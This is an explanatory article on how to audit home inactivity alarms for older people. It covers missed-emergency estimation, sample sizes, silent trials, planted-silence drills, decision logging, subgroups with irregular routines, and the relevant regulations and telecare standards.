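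This correction becomes unstable when the sample contains only a few misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical cancer screening study of 500 people in which finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77 to 87 percent. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test whose researchers found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent. A single miss would have lowered that figure to 70 percent.

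The problem is worse for home emergencies, which are rarer than disease in these examples. If the service above rang one in ten of its members each day, it would make about 9,000 calls and find two of the 20 missed emergencies on average. It would have a 12 percent chance of finding none and reporting that it caught 100 percent of emergencies, and a 13 percent chance of finding four or more and reporting 43 percent or less.

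*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no number of checks on flagged cases can establish a useful upper limit on how many cases were missed. It also proves that ruling out m misses among N unflagged cases takes on the order of N/m checks. For this service, being 95 percent sure that it missed fewer than five emergencies would mean checking about 41,000 of its 91,000 person-days and finding none that it missed.

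The service can save calls by checking suspicious days more often. If 2 percent of days include a silence that came close to the deadline, it could check half of those days and one in 50 of the others, about 2,700 calls in all. Each missed emergency found in the suspicious group would then count as two, and each one found elsewhere as 50. *PinSieve* (2026) describes this kind of weighting in a system that chooses which online content people should review. Its designers log every item's chance of being checked, because the weights depend on it, and cap extreme weights. The cap makes the estimate vary less but undercounts emergencies on the days that looked most ordinary.

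A service could run daily reassurance calls like Wake County's alongside its sensors for the length of an audit. The calls would still miss a fall that the person chose not to mention. Fleming and Brayne's weekly postal reports partly avoided this problem.

### How much data is enough

Fifty emergencies give only a rough estimate of a system's sensitivity. If it catches 40 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent. With 100 real cases and a sensitivity near 85 percent, the margin is about 8.5 points either way, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on software that scans records of AI tests. At the San Francisco rate for people of 85 and over, collecting 50 emergencies would take about 1,850 person-years. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* notes that many published validation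 studies are too small.

When an audit of n emergencies finds no misses, the *rule of three* gives an upper 95 percent confidence limit of about 3/n for the true miss rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and advises readers to check first how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same check matters here because a service that relies on complaints will nearly always find no misses. For small samples, the table uses the exact formula.

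| Emergencies, none missed | Person-years needed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 45% |
| 50 | 250 | 6% |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1% |

The n in the rule has to be the number of emergencies. If a service checks 1,000 random days without an alarm and finds everyone well, it can conclude only that it misses fewer than about three emergencies per 1,000 days. At one emergency every five years, only about half an emergency is expected in 1,000 days, so a system that never raised an alarm would pass the same test more often than not.

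The first row of the table covers a six-month pilot in 50 homes, where the organisers can expect about five emergencies. Even if the system catches all five, its sensitivity could be as low as 55 percent, so they should report "five emergencies, none missed" without a percentage. The pilot would also produce about 820 false alarms at Wilhelm and Wahl's rate, and it would show how often people answer a prompt and how long responders take.

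Overstating what a pilot has shown can affect its participants. Fritz and colleagues told participants that a lack of alerts did not mean they were healthy, yet one participant with recent symptoms still took the lack of an alert to mean they were well.

### A French trial with no published results

The 3-PEGASE trial in Toulouse had several features that a good audit needs. Piau, Lepage and colleagues published the plan in *Real-Time Detection of Behavioral Anomalies of Older People Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), before the trial had finished. They would follow 25 frail or disabled people aged 75 and over who lived alone for six months, using motion sensors and a door sensor in each home. For the first month, the software would learn each person's routine and send no automatic alerts. After that, it would send alerts to a telecare worker, day or night.

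After each automatic alert, a research assistant would ask the participant, the carer and the telecare worker whether it had been relevant to alert them. Every two months, the assistant would also record all major medical events, meaning any that brought a doctor or paramedic to the home or led to an emergency call. Because the assistant would ask about these events whether or not an alert had sounded, the trial's records could include events that the system had missed and the service's own files would leave out.

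The plan also has weaknesses. Five months of alerts for 25 people comes to about ten person-years, which would include about two emergencies at the rate assumed here. The researchers made no formal sample-size calculation because they knew of no comparable study. If participants averaged two alerts each and half were relevant, they expected to estimate the share of relevant alerts to within about 15 percentage points. That share is the positive predictive value, but the protocol's stated main aim is to measure "sensitivity and specificity", and opinions about the alerts that were sent can't show which alerts were missed. A frail person may also forget a fall from seven weeks ago, and someone who has died can't report it.

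The researchers planned to compare whether a person had any alert in a period with whether they had a major event in that period. An alert about restless sleep in January could then count as detecting a fall in February.

The researchers expected to finish the trial in July 2020. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Predictive Platform for PEople aGed and Requiring ASsistancE*, a copy of the registry entry, lists it as completed with 25 participants and gives no results. The only related publication listed on Syfrah, another site that copies trial records, is the protocol, and nothing appears to have come out since. This could have an innocent explanation, such as the pandemic, which began during the last months of the planned schedule, but nobody can use the trial as evidence that the system works or that it doesn't.

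### Running silently and replaying the logs

A service can test new software in a *silent trial*, in which the software receives live data and records what it would have done, but nobody who cares for the person sees the output. *STEP* (2026), which describes a platform for silent trials in pathology, requires developers to freeze the software beforehand and keep enough records to reconstruct every case. In homes, the new software would run alongside an existing pendant or daily call, and an auditor would later compare the alarms it recorded with what happened.

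Researchers tend to skip the comparison. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was really wrong with the patients. The review found no formal guidelines, though an international project called CANAIRI is now writing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

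A silent trial also leaves out the responders, so it can't show whether a neighbour would have come or whether repeated false alarms would have worn an operator out. Running one in a home raises an ethical problem too, because the hidden output may be the only sign that someone is lying on the floor. Organisers should decide in advance how probable an emergency must be before someone rings the resident, and should record each such call as an intervention.

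*Replay* means running the stored signals through the software again with a different deadline. It takes little effort, and it works better for testing shorter deadlines than longer ones. Suppose a service has used an eight-hour deadline. A replay at six hours raises extra alarms for silences that nobody checked, but if the kettle went on at seven hours, the woman was probably fine (unless the person who put it on was a carer who had just found her). A replay at ten hours is harder to interpret because staff rang at eight hours and their call ended many of the silences, so nobody knows how long those would have lasted.

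A deadline chosen by replay will look too good on the data used to choose it. *PinSieve* picks its thresholds on one month's data and freezes them before testing on the next month's. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari likewise require auditors to freeze the system and the audit rule before looking at any audit results.

Replays and silent trials should score each alarm as well as each person, since the sepsis model scored far better per patient than per prediction. Per-person scoring counts a woman with 33 false alarms and one fall in a year as a success, even if her last alarm came in March and she fell in October. An auditor can avoid this by counting an alarm as correct only if it sounded after the emergency began and early enough to help.

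### Planted silences

Replays test the software, and a planted silence tests everyone who has to act on it. The procedure could run as follows:

1. A member agrees to take part in drills, and the service agrees with her, her contacts and local responders how far a drill may go.
2. At a random time, the test software withholds her movement signals but lets the heartbeats through. In an empty test flat, a device can simply stop reporting movement.
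3. A supervisor stays in touch with her throughout, so that a real emergency during the drill gets help.
4. The service records when the last movement signal arrived, when the alarm sounded, when an operator picked it up, when each call went out and when someone reached the door.
5. The supervisor ends the drill before anyone calls the police or forces a lock.

Few researchers measure how long this chain takes. *PATROL*, a paper on monitoring older people, points out that evaluations of fall detectors with accuracies of 94 and 97.5 percent did not report how long the systems took to alert a carer or how long the carer took to respond. In the trial by Fritz and colleagues, only 6 percent of the health workers' and nurses' responses to alerts came within an hour. That system was not for emergencies, but an emergency service that never times its weekend responses could have similar delays.

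Real emergencies are usually too rare to show how often the escalation chain fails, but a service can run enough drills to estimate it. Sixty drills without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 5 percent. This estimate covers only failures after the signals stop, because signals stop more cleanly in a drill or simulation than in a real emergency. Operators who suspect a drill may hurry more or less than usual, so staff should know that drills happen but not when. Drills also try responders' patience, so a service should count each one as a false alarm when it works out their workload.

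Both kinds of test go out of date. An auditor should rerun a fixed set of recorded silences after every software update, and plant a new silence after a sensor replacement, a house move or a stay in hospital. If the system keeps learning its baseline from new data, the baseline will change even without an update. Evidence that services retest in this way is limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

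### What to log for each decision

An auditor can reconstruct a decision only from what the system recorded at the time. One entry might read:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected signal | Movement in the kitchen, usually by 08:30 |
| Deadline | 10:10, from the past 70 days; software version 4.2 |
| Explanations considered | Away: front door unused since 21:40. Sensor fault: all heartbeats arriving. Asleep: bed sensor empty since 07:45 |
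| Probability of harm | 4% |
| Steps taken | Phoned 10:11, no answer. Neighbour asked 10:14, at the door 10:31 |
| Outcome | On the bathroom floor since about 07:50, conscious; ambulance called 10:34 |

The system should keep the same record for near misses, where a silence ended just before the deadline or the software decided against an alarm because the person seemed to be out. Without these entries, an auditor has no list of silences that raised no alarm to sample from. Each entry should include the probability that the silence would be checked later, so that the auditor can weight the sample correctly.

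If a language model writes the explanations, the log should also include the readings the model had, because a model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its decision. The outcome field needs a separate value for cases where nobody found out what happened, because if staff leave the field blank, someone will eventually count the blanks as false alarms. The log also shows when an old woman is alone or away, so the service should restrict access to it and delete it on a fixed date.

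### People whose days are irregular

An average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. Suppose a nurse alternates weeks of day and night shifts. Over a month she has slept at every time of day, so a deadline based on her longest usual silence is always eight hours or more. If she and a retired neighbour with fixed habits each needed help at half past nine in the morning, the neighbour might get it after three hours, while the nurse would wait until evening. A fixed five-hour daytime rule would instead cause a false alarm nearly every day she sleeps after a night shift.

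One participant told Fritz and colleagues, "my pattern is different from others, and the system was not getting it". The researchers concluded that standard thresholds raised irrelevant alerts for some people and missed meaningful changes in others. Disability can cause errors well before the check-in prompt. A wheelchair user may slide out of the chair without the impact a fall detector is designed to detect, and someone who spends most of the day in bed produces little movement for a motion sensor to pick up.

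Pilots often leave out the people most likely to expose these faults. Fritz and colleagues excluded people with dementia, severe mental illness or pets that could disturb the sensors, and 3-PEGASE enrolled only people who could walk without help. Those exclusions are reasonable for a first trial, but a system that passes is still untested on the people left out.

Measuring sensitivity separately for each group multiplies the data an audit needs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, for drug side effects, that the rule of three applies within subgroups. If a tenth of the members in a 250 person-year audit work shifts, they will have about five emergencies, and even if the system misses none of them, its true miss rate could still be 45 percent. Auditors can learn more from plentiful data, by comparing groups' false alarms, unanswered prompts and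 typical deadlines, and by planting silences more often in homes with irregular routines than in regular ones. If a nurse's planted silence takes nine hours to raise an alarm, auditors have found the problem without anyone being hurt.

### What rules and standards require

The EU's AI Act regulates a system according to the risk of its use. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* lists medical devices among those products.

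Whether a home alarm counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The Act's stand-alone list includes software that dispatches emergency services, but software that decides whether to ring a neighbour may fall outside it. An alarm could also qualify as the safety component of a regulated product. The amendments narrowed that term. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically qualify if their failure poses no danger, but an alarm that misses an event plainly does pose a danger.

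For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic logging and a statement of accuracy in the instructions, but sets no minimum sensitivity. Stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments also let companies process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to detect bias, but Orrick notes that they don't require companies to look for it.

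European telecare standards concern the service more than the software. CEN's *Service model for social care alarms* (2020) sets out roles, processes and good practice across the service chain. According to Genorma, EN 50134-7 covers alarm monitoring, response arrangements and record-keeping, but not informal arrangements between a person and their family, so a check-in app that emails a user's daughter would probably fall outside it.

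Gateshead Council's *Our Telecare Services Association (TSA) membership* lists response-time targets for British telecare. Staff should answer 97.5 percent of alarm calls within a minute and 99.9 percent within three, and 90 percent of mobile responders should arrive within 45 minutes. Gateshead's call handlers met both call-answering targets in the year to January 2023. TSA's *The End-To-End Resilience of Technology Enabled Care Solutions* (2023) also limits how long a monitoring centre may be out of service and how long a signal may take to reach it. In a presentation, the TSA proposed that no critical service should be unavailable for more than an hour. Certified providers must also have an agreed process for passing calls to the emergency services, according to TEC Quality's *TEC Monitoring*.

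These targets all measure time from when a device raises an alarm, so a service could meet every one while its sensors missed half of the emergencies. Guidance on Camden Council's website even allows providers to leave "background alarms such as inactivity monitors", which are triggered by a missing signal, out of their call-answering figures.

NHS organisations that deploy health software must also prepare a safety case under the DCB0160 standard. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a hospital team used results from a silent trial to prepare one. A telecare service could do the same.

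In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on medical devices one at a time. It cleared Google's loss-of-pulse detection, which caught about 67 percent of simulated arrests, so it evidently doesn't insist on near-perfect sensitivity when missing an arrest leaves the wearer no worse off than having no watch. Of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective study, according to *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026). When a hospital runs a silent trial first, a research ethics board must decide whether the software is a medical device and must require tests for bias between groups, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

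None of these rules sets a maximum share of missed events. Such a limit would be hard for a regulator to enforce while services count their own misses, and a badly designed one would reward the services that look least for them. A more useful first step would be to require every provider to link its records to ambulance, hospital and death records once a year, and to publish the number of misses beside the number of person-years.
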